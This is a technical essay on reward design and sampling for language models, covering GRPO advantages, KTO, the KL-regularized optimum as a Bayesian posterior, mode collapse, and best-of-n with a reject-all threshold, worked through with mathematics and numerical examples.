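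In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat this as a waste of hard problems. When the first few answers to a prompt all fail, their method draws another batch, for example twenty answers at a more random setting. It keeps only the answers that pass, which are under 5 per cent of the extra samples, and stores them so that the model can train on them again. The trigger for the extra search is absolute, since it depends only on whether any answer has passed. Like Simon's persistent chooser, the method keeps its standard and looks for more options. But the standard is in the code around GRPO, and the advantage formula itself still treats a group in which every answer fails the same as one in which every answer passes.

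Whether an answer passes does not depend on the other answers in its group, but in a mixed group its effect on training does. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) calculate that with $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. In a group of sixteen, a lone correct answer gets about 3.87, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. This makes sense if rare successes reflect rare good reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, however, blind guessing would produce four correct answers out of sixteen on average, so a lone correct answer may well be a lucky guess, yet it gets the same high weight. Wang and colleagues propose giving every correct answer the same weight, however many others in its group are correct. For a small Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on eight mathematics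 benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6 per cent.

### Does subtracting the average change the goal?

It would be easy to blame the group average for GRPO's indifference to absolute quality. For ordinary rewards, that would be a mistake. Training on expected reward averages, over sampled answers, the reward times the direction that makes the answer more probable. If a developer subtracts some number $b$ from every reward, the average update changes by $b$ times

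$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Here $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the model's weights. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting $b$ therefore doesn't change the average update, and a well-chosen $b$ makes individual updates less noisy. The group average is a valid choice of $b$ as long as the other answers' rewards don't depend on the answer being scored. The average also includes that answer's own reward, but this only shrinks the update by a constant factor.

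Suppose, then, that a checking rule gives −1 for a failure and a developer trains on the raw rewards. Four failures now push all four answers down instead of giving no signal. If the model can only fail on this prompt, these pushes cancel out over many draws. If it can occasionally pass, the raw rewards and the centred ones still point the same way on average. Expected reward was already indifferent to a uniform shift, and centring the rewards only makes that visible in each group. (Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate matter, because it changes how much weight different groups get.)

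This reasoning fails when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Developers use such rewards to keep models from giving everyone the same answer, for instance by paying a bonus for being unlike one's groupmates. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that for a group of $K$ answers the expected update, without division by the standard deviation, follows

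$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y), \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{K-1},$$

where own$(y)$ is the reward that answer $y$ can expect for itself and ext$(y)$ is the total that its groupmates can expect when $y$ is among them. Maximizing the group's average reward would require $\alpha = +1$. GRPO's negative $\alpha$ means that an answer gains by lowering its groupmates' rewards, and Gao and colleagues show that the payoffs are those of a zero-sum tournament.

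With two samples, the diversity bonus has no effect. Suppose two answers each have quality 0.8, and the reward triples the score when they differ. Both get 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are identical. Either way, each answer's reward equals the group average, so its advantage is zero. In larger groups the bonus has some effect, but always less than half its proper weight. It has a third of that weight with four samples and three sevenths with eight.

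Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so that its answers would match the spread of opinion there. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer, and the squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version with $\alpha = +1$ reduced the error to 0.08. They also trained models to write varied answers to open-ended prompts. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten tries.

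These experiments used no KL penalty, and Yang and colleagues' translation scores depend on the whole group of answers. The usual justification for subtracting the average therefore doesn't apply to them. When each answer's reward depends only on that answer, ext$(y)$ is constant and GRPO is not a tournament in this sense.

### Rewards with an absolute meaning

Premise 1 was about all rewards, but many rewards do not come from comparisons. The clearest example is a checking rule that marks a sum right or wrong. Lambert also describes *outcome reward models*, which learn from answers that people or programs have individually marked correct or incorrect. These models estimate the probability that an answer is correct, so an estimate of 0.5 means the same thing on every prompt. Developers lose this absolute information if they instead use the marks to form pairs, in which a correct answer beats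 an incorrect one, and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to them. The result is an ordinary comparative reward with no fixed zero.

Rating scales can also fix an absolute point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to assign probabilities to a fixed set of ratings, and labels some of the compared answers "good", "normal" or "bad". Training moves each labeled answer's rating into the part of the scale that matches its label. The labels hardly affected how well the models ranked answers. Average scores over three benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 64.9 for the smallest model and from 67.6 to 68.6 for the largest. Rho and Lee's reject-all option is another way to fix an absolute point.

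KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, takes absolute labels directly into the training of the language model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced pairs of answers with single answers marked desirable or undesirable. For each one, as *SLIME* (2026) sets out the formula, the model minimizes

$$\lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big) \ \text{if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)) \ \text{if undesirable}.$$

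Here $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the answer to the reference model's, and the $\lambda$s weight the two kinds of label. The reference point $z_0$ is based on the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average implicit reward over the trained model's own answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it on the assumption that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have said. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of one to thirty billion parameters.

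In many of those experiments, the desirable answers were the winners of earlier comparisons and the undesirable ones were the losers. "Desirable" then means only that an answer was preferred to another, even though the label looks like an absolute judgment. The label can be an absolute judgment if labellers assess each answer by itself.

Someone defending the charge can accept all this and reply that the optimizer discards the absolute information. Suppose a checking rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If these rewards are changed to 6 and 5, best-of-n returns the same draft, GRPO computes the same advantages, and the KL-regularized optimum stays the same. When every possible answer to a prompt gets the same reward, that optimum is the reference model, whether the answers all pass or all fail.

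The reply is correct for best-of-n and KL-regularized training, but KTO is a partial exception. If labellers mark four answers to a prompt as undesirable, KTO lowers the probability of all four, whereas it would raise their probability if all four were marked desirable. Changing all the labels together therefore changes the training. But probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of these four answers raises the probability of answers that nobody has labelled.

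The reply also does not prove enough to defend the charge. A pass/fail reward is Simon's two-valued payoff, and it treats all passing answers the same. If C and D pass and A and B fail, KL-regularized training makes C and D more likely but keeps C three times as likely as D, as in the reference model, even if D is better by some other measure. Differences between rewards are enough to convey this payoff whenever a prompt has both passing and failing answers. The distinction is lost only when every answer fails, and a fixed reward for "I don't know", set between the rewards for failing and passing, would restore it.

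## How the KL-regularized optimum weighs reward against the reference model

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. As the previous section showed, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the optimum. The formula also gives how much extra reward a rare answer needs to become more likely than a common one, and so how closely the optimum resembles a maximizer.

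### Where the formula comes from

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into one more term, $-\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

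$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \cdot e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every answer, so it has to be the normalizing factor $1/Z$.

The condition on the left also explains why the optimum spreads probability across answers. Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants, the reward minus $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be equal for every answer. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, this common value is about 1.23. D has a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1.77, because it is almost six times as likely as in the reference model. A has a reward of 0, and the log term adds 1.23 because A is less likely than in the reference model. If D's total were higher than A's, moving a little more probability to D would raise the objective, but it would also increase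 D's penalty, lowering its total.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that there is only one optimum $\pi^*$. Rearranging the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. Every other distribution therefore has a lower objective than $\pi^*$, by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. In the example, at $\beta = 1$, the objective is about 1.23 for the optimum, 0.75 for the untrained reference model, and roughly 0 for a model that always answers D.

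### The log-odds form

Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels $Z$, and taking logarithms of the ratio leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The log-odds of two answers equal their reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. No third answer enters the comparison.

In the example, the reference model produces C three times as often as D, so the log-odds of D relative to C start at $-\log 3$, or about −1.10. D's reward is one point higher. At $\beta = 1$, this gap adds 1 to the log-odds, which brings them to −0.10, and C remains slightly more likely. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same gap adds 2, which brings them to +0.90 and makes D about two and a half times as likely as C.

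| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 3.00 |

As $\beta$ falls, the most likely answer changes from A to B at about 1.96, from B to C at about 1.44, and from C to D at about 0.91. Between 1.96 and 0.91, the most likely answer is neither the most likely one under the reference model nor the one with the highest reward.

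*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-odds form to predict such crossings. In one simulation with two groups of good answers, each answer with a reward of 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as each answer with a reward of 1. The formula gives a crossing at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the simulated optimum switched from the lower-reward group to the higher-reward group between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

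If an answer is ten times less likely than another under the reference model, it needs $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, of extra reward to be equally likely under the KL-regularized optimum. The gap can be far larger for answers of realistic length, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose two answers are each 200 tokens long, and every token in the first has 95 per cent of the probability of the corresponding token in the second. The first answer is then almost 30,000 times less likely, although a reader might notice no difference in how natural the two sound. It needs about 10 points of extra reward at $\beta = 1$, and about 1 point at $\beta = 0.1$.

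### Limits, ties and answers the model never gives

As $\beta$ grows, the reward term in the log-odds shrinks to zero and the optimum approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the reward gap outweighs any fixed reference odds, and all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward.

Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their reference odds at every $\beta$, like C and D in the earlier case where a checking rule passed only those two. As $\beta$ approaches zero in that case, the optimum gives C three quarters of the time and D one quarter. Dymetman calls this limit the "filtered model", meaning the reference model conditioned on giving a correct answer. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, however, every mixture of C and D is equally good, including D every time, because they all earn the full reward. Any positive penalty, however weak, breaks the tie in favour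 of the mixture closest to the reference model. The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is $\log 5$, about 1.6, compared with about 3 for always answering D.

For pass/fail rewards, Dymetman also calculates the $\beta$ needed for a chosen pass rate. A 90 per cent pass rate requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90 per cent of the time, no reward is needed and $\beta$ is infinite. A given $\beta$ therefore doesn't guarantee a particular level of performance, even when the reward has an absolute meaning. Developers who want a specific pass rate have to measure the reference model's pass rate first.

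An answer with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, since the formula multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Exact zeros are rare, because language models usually give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same fact that the optimum cannot collapse onto one answer, because every answer keeps some probability. That is true, but the probability can be negligible, as with A, which keeps about one in a trillion at $\beta = 0.1$.

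### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule takes a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same structure, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that KL-regularized training is better understood this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the paper behind the Alignment Forum post discussed earlier. In their view, training updates a model of text to account for new evidence rather than searching for the best answer.

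To sample from the optimum at $\beta = 1$, we first lower all the rewards in the example by 3, which leaves the optimum unchanged and gives A to D scores of −3, −2, −1 and 0. We then draw an answer from the reference model and accept it with probability $e^{r}$, which is 5 per cent for A, 14 per cent for B, 37 per cent for C and 100 per cent for D. If we reject it, we draw another. The accepted answers follow the probabilities in the $\beta = 1$ row of the table, although we never compare two drafts or search for the highest score.

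Korbak and colleagues support their view with what they call a double dissociation. Maximizing reward with no KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while generative distributional control, which trains a model towards a target distribution without maximizing any reward, gets results comparable to KL-regularized training. They infer that KL-regularized training works because it matches a distribution, and that describing it as reward maximization is optional. Researchers at Anthropic had found that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why. They also acknowledge that it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

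The evidence in this update is unusual because a developer chooses it instead of observing it. The developer specifies the reward, which serves as the evidence, and sets its weight with $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which endorses the Bayesian reading, notes that a strong KL penalty produces a modest update, while with no penalty the evidence is treated as certain.

The sampling procedure also contains no standard, even though it rejects drafts. If all four acceptance probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the procedure would need about 600 drafts to accept one instead of about 6, but the accepted answers would follow the same distribution. The difficulty of finding an acceptable draft affects only $Z$, and dividing by $Z$ removes it from the optimum. A Bayesian, by contrast, can use a small $Z$ as a warning that the prior fits the evidence badly.

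### Randomness as a price

The Bayesian reading is consistent with the optimum being a maximizer, because Dymetman's rearrangement of the objective shows that matching the posterior and maximizing reward minus the KL penalty are the same problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this by defining the posterior and the maximizer separately and showing that they are the same distribution. The dispute is therefore about which description captures the purpose of training, and in particular whether a developer should want the model's answers to be random.

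Paul Christiano, who argued in a comment on the Alignment Forum post that the best action is not random, regarded staying close to the original distribution as more of a hack than a principle. He valued the penalty for practical reasons: it keeps the model trying varied answers during training, and it slows the model's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. On this reading, developers accept randomness because their reward models are imperfect and their search for good answers is incomplete. Another commenter argued that a weather forecast should spread its probability over several outcomes, but someone who needs the shortest way through a maze gains nothing from choosing randomly among the five shortest.

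Korbak replied that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Text written by people contains knowledge and values that the reward model may lack, so the prior can make up for some of the reward model's errors. The paper also acknowledges that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, but argues that a model with a full distribution lets developers measure its uncertainty, and that the most likely output is often poor.

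Both sides can point to a term in the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the negative of the KL divergence into two parts, the model's entropy (a measure of how random its answers are) and the average of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over its answers. The full objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big] + \beta\, H(\pi),$$

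where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy. Without the entropy term, the best model would always give the answer with the highest $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta = 1$ that is C, with a score of 0.10, just ahead of D with 0.004. B scores −0.20 and A −0.69. The preference for typical answers is thus enough to move the top place from D to C, while the spread over four answers comes from the separate bonus for randomness. Someone who shares Christiano's view could keep the first part and drop the second. The resulting model would be a strict maximizer, though not of the reward.

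The accusation of maximizing was about reward, and at $\beta = 1$ the optimum gives the highest-reward answer less than a third of the time. Someone might still argue that even the random model maximizes, because at the optimum every answer has the same total of 1.23 and choosing any of several tied options counts as maximizing. But each total includes a penalty based on how often the model itself gives that answer, so the totals can't be used to rank answers by quality. Korbak and colleagues make a related point when they call the reward-maximization description "just a redescription".

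### How ordinary settings concentrate the optimum

That defence requires $\beta$ to be fairly large compared with the gaps between rewards, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that in practice it often isn't. They take $\beta = 0.001$ as a commonly used value. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the log-odds formula gives $0.1/0.001 = 100$, which makes the better-scoring answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The optimum is still technically random, but it would almost never produce the lower-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the KL penalty as only counteracting a pressure towards collapse that comes from expected reward itself, so that developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

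GX-Chen and colleagues extend the argument to verifiers that give every correct answer the same reward. If the reference model gives one correct answer a much higher probability than the others, the optimal policy does too, and lowering $\beta$ does not make the rarer answers more likely relative to it.

Whether this objective is "designed to mode collapse" depends on how diversity is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as diverse only if every high-reward answer is likely, a standard the filtered model fails whenever the reference model was already lopsided. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, treat preserving the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers as an advantage of KL-regularized training. They show that when a model instead learns from its own successful answers,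 the optimum can widen the gap between a common correct answer and a rare one. The two papers agree on the formula but measure diversity against different baselines. With equal rewards, the exact optimum creates no new imbalance among correct answers, so any further narrowing seen in training must have another source.

With graded rewards, however, if one answer scores even slightly above the rest and $\beta$ is small enough, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that answer. The difference in score may be only an error in the reward model.

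It is less clear how often developers get near this optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers don't always include an explicit KL penalty and rarely train until the model stops changing. Jacob Hilton wrote in the Alignment Forum discussion that, with suitable settings, developers can drop the penalty from PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) because PPO already limits how far each update moves the model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. If training stops early, the model may be far less concentrated than the formula implies at $\beta = 0.001$.

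GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that brings in a threshold. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first picks out the answers whose reward is at least some level $\tau$. The likeliest of these under the reference model becomes the anchor $z$, and every answer $y$ that reaches $\tau$ gets a new reward,

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

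The addition exactly offsets an answer's lower probability under the reference model, so all these answers end up equally likely. In the running example with $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, C is the anchor and D's reward rises from 3 to about 3.10. C and D then each have a probability of 0.31. On open-ended chat prompts, MARA produced an average of 4.14 to 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the version, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. It also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model that wasn't used in training.

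MARA treats the answers that reach the threshold $\tau$ as equals, but it doesn't forbid the others. In the example, A and B still have a combined probability of about 0.37. If no answer reaches $\tau$, the rewards and the optimum are unchanged. In the chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so a batch with low rewards lowers the threshold, much as a run of poor offers lowers the aspiration level of Simon's house seller.

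### Likelihood and adequacy

For moderate values of $\beta$, the reference model limits reward maximization by weighting answers according to how likely it was to produce them, not whether they are good enough.

Suppose A is a dangerous mistake about drug interactions that the reference model makes half the time. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum still gives A about 15 per cent of the time. If the reference model made the mistake 80 per cent of the time instead, with the same rewards and the same odds among B, C and D, the optimum would give A 41 per cent of the time. The optimum would give an equally dangerous answer well under 1 per cent of the time if the reference model gave it only once in 200 tries.

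This problem becomes more serious because the formula assigns probabilities to exact texts, and there may be thousands of ways to phrase the same bad advice. If all the phrasings have the same reward, their combined probability under the optimum equals that of a single answer with that reward and their combined reference probability. A mistake spread across many phrasings therefore keeps as much probability as an equally common and equally rewarded mistake that the model always words the same way.

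A developer can make A rarer by lowering $\beta$. In the example, A's probability falls below 1 per cent at a $\beta$ of about 0.45, where D's probability is about 0.7. But a lower $\beta$ also weakens the reference model's protection against errors in the reward. If D's high score is a mistake by the reward model, lowering $\beta$ this far nearly eliminates one bad answer but makes another the usual output. The formula has no term for whether A or D is acceptable, so it cannot separate the two cases at any value of $\beta$.

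Korbak's defence of the prior still has some merit. If most of what the reference model writes is sensible, a likely answer is more often adequate than an unlikely one, so favouring likely answers will usually help. But this depends on the model and the prompt. On prompts where the model is usually wrong, favouring likely answers means favouring wrong ones.

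## Best-of-n when every candidate is bad

Best-of-n also samples its answers from the reference model, but its only setting is n, the number of answers sampled. A larger n makes it more likely that the batch includes a high-scoring answer. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer in the batch, however rarely the reference model produces that answer, and even if every answer in the batch is bad.

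### Which answer wins

Suppose that no two answers have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of $n$ drafts scores no higher than $y$ only if every draft does, and because the drafts are independent this has probability $F(y)^n$. Beirami and colleagues subtract the cases in which every draft scores strictly lower, which leaves the probability that best-of-n returns $y$ itself:

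$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

In the running example, $F$ is 0.50 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.95 for C and 1 for D. With four drafts, C is selected with probability $0.95^4 - 0.80^4$, or about 0.40.

| Drafts | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.71 |
| 13 | under 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 2.43 |
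| 32 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.81 |

B is the most likely winner with two or three drafts, C with four to twelve, and D with thirteen or more. Best-of-4 has about the same average reward as the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$, which averaged 1.76, but it returns A less than half as often and also returns D less often.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. The answer's best-of-$n$ probability, $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, factors into its reference probability, $F(y) - F^-(y)$, times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1. Intuitively, an answer must be drawn to be selected, and its chance of appearing in $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in one.

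The KL-regularized optimum has no such cap. Suppose the reference model also gives a fifth answer, E, one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum gives E more than 99 per cent of the time. Best-of-32 returns E at most 32 times in a million, because E is almost never among the 32 samples.

Best-of-n therefore always picks the highest-scoring draft in the batch, but that draft may not be the highest-scoring answer the model could write. The system has to draw 59 drafts for D to win 95 per cent of the time. A top answer with a reference probability of one in a million would need about three million drafts to win as often.

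### A batch with nothing acceptable in it

If a single draft reaches an acceptability threshold with probability $p$, all $n$ drafts fall short with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls quickly as $n$ grows if good answers are common. In a two-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, the better and worse answers are equally likely, so best-of-10 returns the worse one about once in a thousand tries.

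On a hard prompt, the probability that every draft fails shrinks slowly as the number of drafts grows. If each draft has a 0.02 probability of being acceptable, all drafts in a batch of 32 fail about 52 per cent of the time, and it takes 114 drafts to bring that failure rate below 10 per cent. If the model cannot write an acceptable answer at all, every batch fails.

Plain best-of-n returns an answer in all of these cases, because even a list of failing scores has a highest one. The output doesn't show whether that answer was the best of a good batch or the least bad of 32 failures. To tell the two apart, a system would need a cut-off for the winning score and a score on which a cut-off is meaningful, and Rho and Lee try to provide both.

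### Letting labellers reject every answer

Rho and Lee base their model of how a labeller picks one answer or rejects them all on the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose among products or ways of travelling, where buying nothing or staying at home is one of the options. Each option, including rejection, has an underlying value to the labeller. Random noise shifts each value a little, and the labeller takes whichever comes out highest. With the usual assumption about the noise, the probabilities are

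$$P(\text{pick } y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}},$$

where $R$ is an answer's value minus the value of rejection. Rejection itself then has a reward of zero, and the 1 in the denominators is $e^0$.

Ordinary comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, and the reject-all option fixes that constant. If answers C and D have rewards of 2 and 3, the formula predicts that labellers reject both about 3.5 per cent of the time. If the rewards are −8 and −7, it predicts that they reject both 99.9 per cent of the time. Among labellers who do pick one, D beats C by the same odds in both cases, so adding the option preserves the ranking information. With the option included, a positive reward means that a labeller offered only that answer would accept it more often than reject it.

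This zero depends on both the prompt and the labellers. Rho and Lee expect a labeller to be stricter with a factual question than with a request for a story, so they let the point of rejection vary with the prompt, though they don't estimate it separately. Labellers may also lower their standards if they see mostly poor answers, as Simon's house seller lowered his aspiration level after a run of poor offers. The reward model would then learn the lowered standard.

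Resampling the training data can also shift the reward's zero point. Suppose labellers see one answer at a time and reject 80 per cent of them. A developer might balance the data by resampling it until acceptances and rejections are equally common. This adds $\log 4$, or about 1.4, to every reward, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from the econometrics of choice. An answer with a true reward of −1 would then score +0.4 and pass a cutoff at zero. The order of the answers would not change, so a check of ranking accuracy would miss the error.

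According to Rho and Lee, labellers for the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could also mark that neither response was valid, but its developers left those cases out of the training data. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used a similar label, "Both bad / cannot judge", in a human audit of its results. That label would be a poor zero point for a reward because it combines answers that annotators know are wrong with answers they cannot assess.

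### A threshold that rises with the number of drafts

With a meaningful zero in place, Rho and Lee also change the sampling. Their method, best of mini-N in-loop, splits a budget of, say, 32 drafts into two batches of 16. After each batch, the system compares the highest-scoring draft so far with a threshold. If the draft passes, the system returns it and stops. If no draft has passed when the budget runs out, the system can return the best one anyway or decline to answer.

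One version, the "inference accelerator", is meant to stop early and keeps its threshold at zero. The other, the "alignment guardrail", is meant to keep bad answers out, and its threshold rises with the number of drafts because reward models make mistakes. A single bad draft rarely scores above zero by accident, but with 32 bad drafts there are 32 chances for this to happen.

The guardrail's threshold $\tau_N$ for $N$ drafts solves

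$$\tilde F(\tau_N)^N = \tilde F(0),$$

where $\tilde F(r)$ is the share of answers to hard prompts that score $r$ or less. The left side is the chance that all $N$ drafts stay at or below the threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single draft stays at or below zero. The equation therefore holds a batch to the same pass rate as one draft. If one answer in 150 to hard prompts scores above zero, the threshold for 32 drafts is the score that only about one in 4,800 exceeds. In Rho and Lee's experiment the thresholds rose from 0.26 for 4 drafts to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

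The calibration has two weaknesses. Each check has the pass rate of a single draft, so a run with two checks can pass up to twice as often. More seriously, the calibration uses the same reward model to identify hard prompts. It draws 150 answers to each prompt and, at the experiment's settings, counts the prompt as hard only if at most one answer scores above zero. If the reward model badly overrates the answers to a prompt, many will score above zero and the calibration will leave that prompt out, even though the guardrail is most needed on such prompts.

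### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on a small scale by training Gemma 3 270M, one of Google's smallest language models, to continue the openings of IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human judgement. It scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and they counted any score above zero as acceptable. To simulate a labeller's choice, they took two continuations and the reject-all option, added random noise to the three scores and recorded the option with the highest result. They fitted the reward model to 10,000 such choices.

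As the number of drafts rose from 1 to 32, the average true score of best-of-n's winners improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. A false acceptance is a winner that the reward model scored above zero and the classifier scored below zero. The guardrail with two batches of 16 reduced false acceptances to 63 and lowered the average true score only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

| Up to 32 drafts | Acceptable, passed | Unacceptable, passed | Unacceptable, failed | Acceptable, failed |
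|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-32, winners checked against zero | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two batches, threshold at zero | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |
| Two batches, rising threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |

The guardrail lowered the average only slightly, but it rejected 548 acceptable answers, compared with 74 for a cut-off at zero (last column). It passed 65.7 per cent of acceptable winners, while the zero cut-off passed 95.4 per cent. The average probably includes the winners that failed the check, since those that passed should have scored higher than the baseline on their own. Whether the guardrail is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a refusal. In a customer-service system, each of those 548 cases would send a customer to a human agent unnecessarily.

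Keeping the threshold at zero produced 225 false acceptances, slightly more than the baseline's 210. It cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but the improvement in reliability came from raising the threshold.

The experiment is too limited to show how well the method would work in a chat assistant. It used one tiny model, one easily measured quality and no human labellers. The simulated labeller was also very noisy. Under the choice formula, if both continuations had the worst possible score of −1, the labeller would still pick one of them 42 per cent of the time. The counts in the results add up to 2,000 for each method, although the text describes 1,000 test prompts.

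A more important gap is that every method compared used the reward model with the reject-all option. Rho and Lee did not try an ordinary pairwise reward model with a cut-off tuned on a few hundred labelled examples, so the results don't show how much the reject-all option contributed. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people or with a larger model.

### Two faults, not one

Rho and Lee attribute the rise in false acceptances to best-of-n choosing the least bad candidate when every candidate is bad, but this explanation doesn't fit their own definition. They define a false acceptance as an unacceptable answer that the reward model scores as acceptable, so each one requires a scoring error. With a perfect reward model, plain best-of-n would still return the least bad candidate when all were unacceptable, but there would be no false acceptances with either 1 candidate or 32.

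With a perfect reward, each new draft either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with a better one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. It also shows that this is not true of training, which can still be very slow if the reward model gives the language model's likely answers nearly equal scores. On the prompt where one draft in fifty is acceptable, best-of-n with a perfect ranking returns an unacceptable answer 98 per cent of the time with 1 draft, 52 per cent with 32 and 13 per cent with 100.

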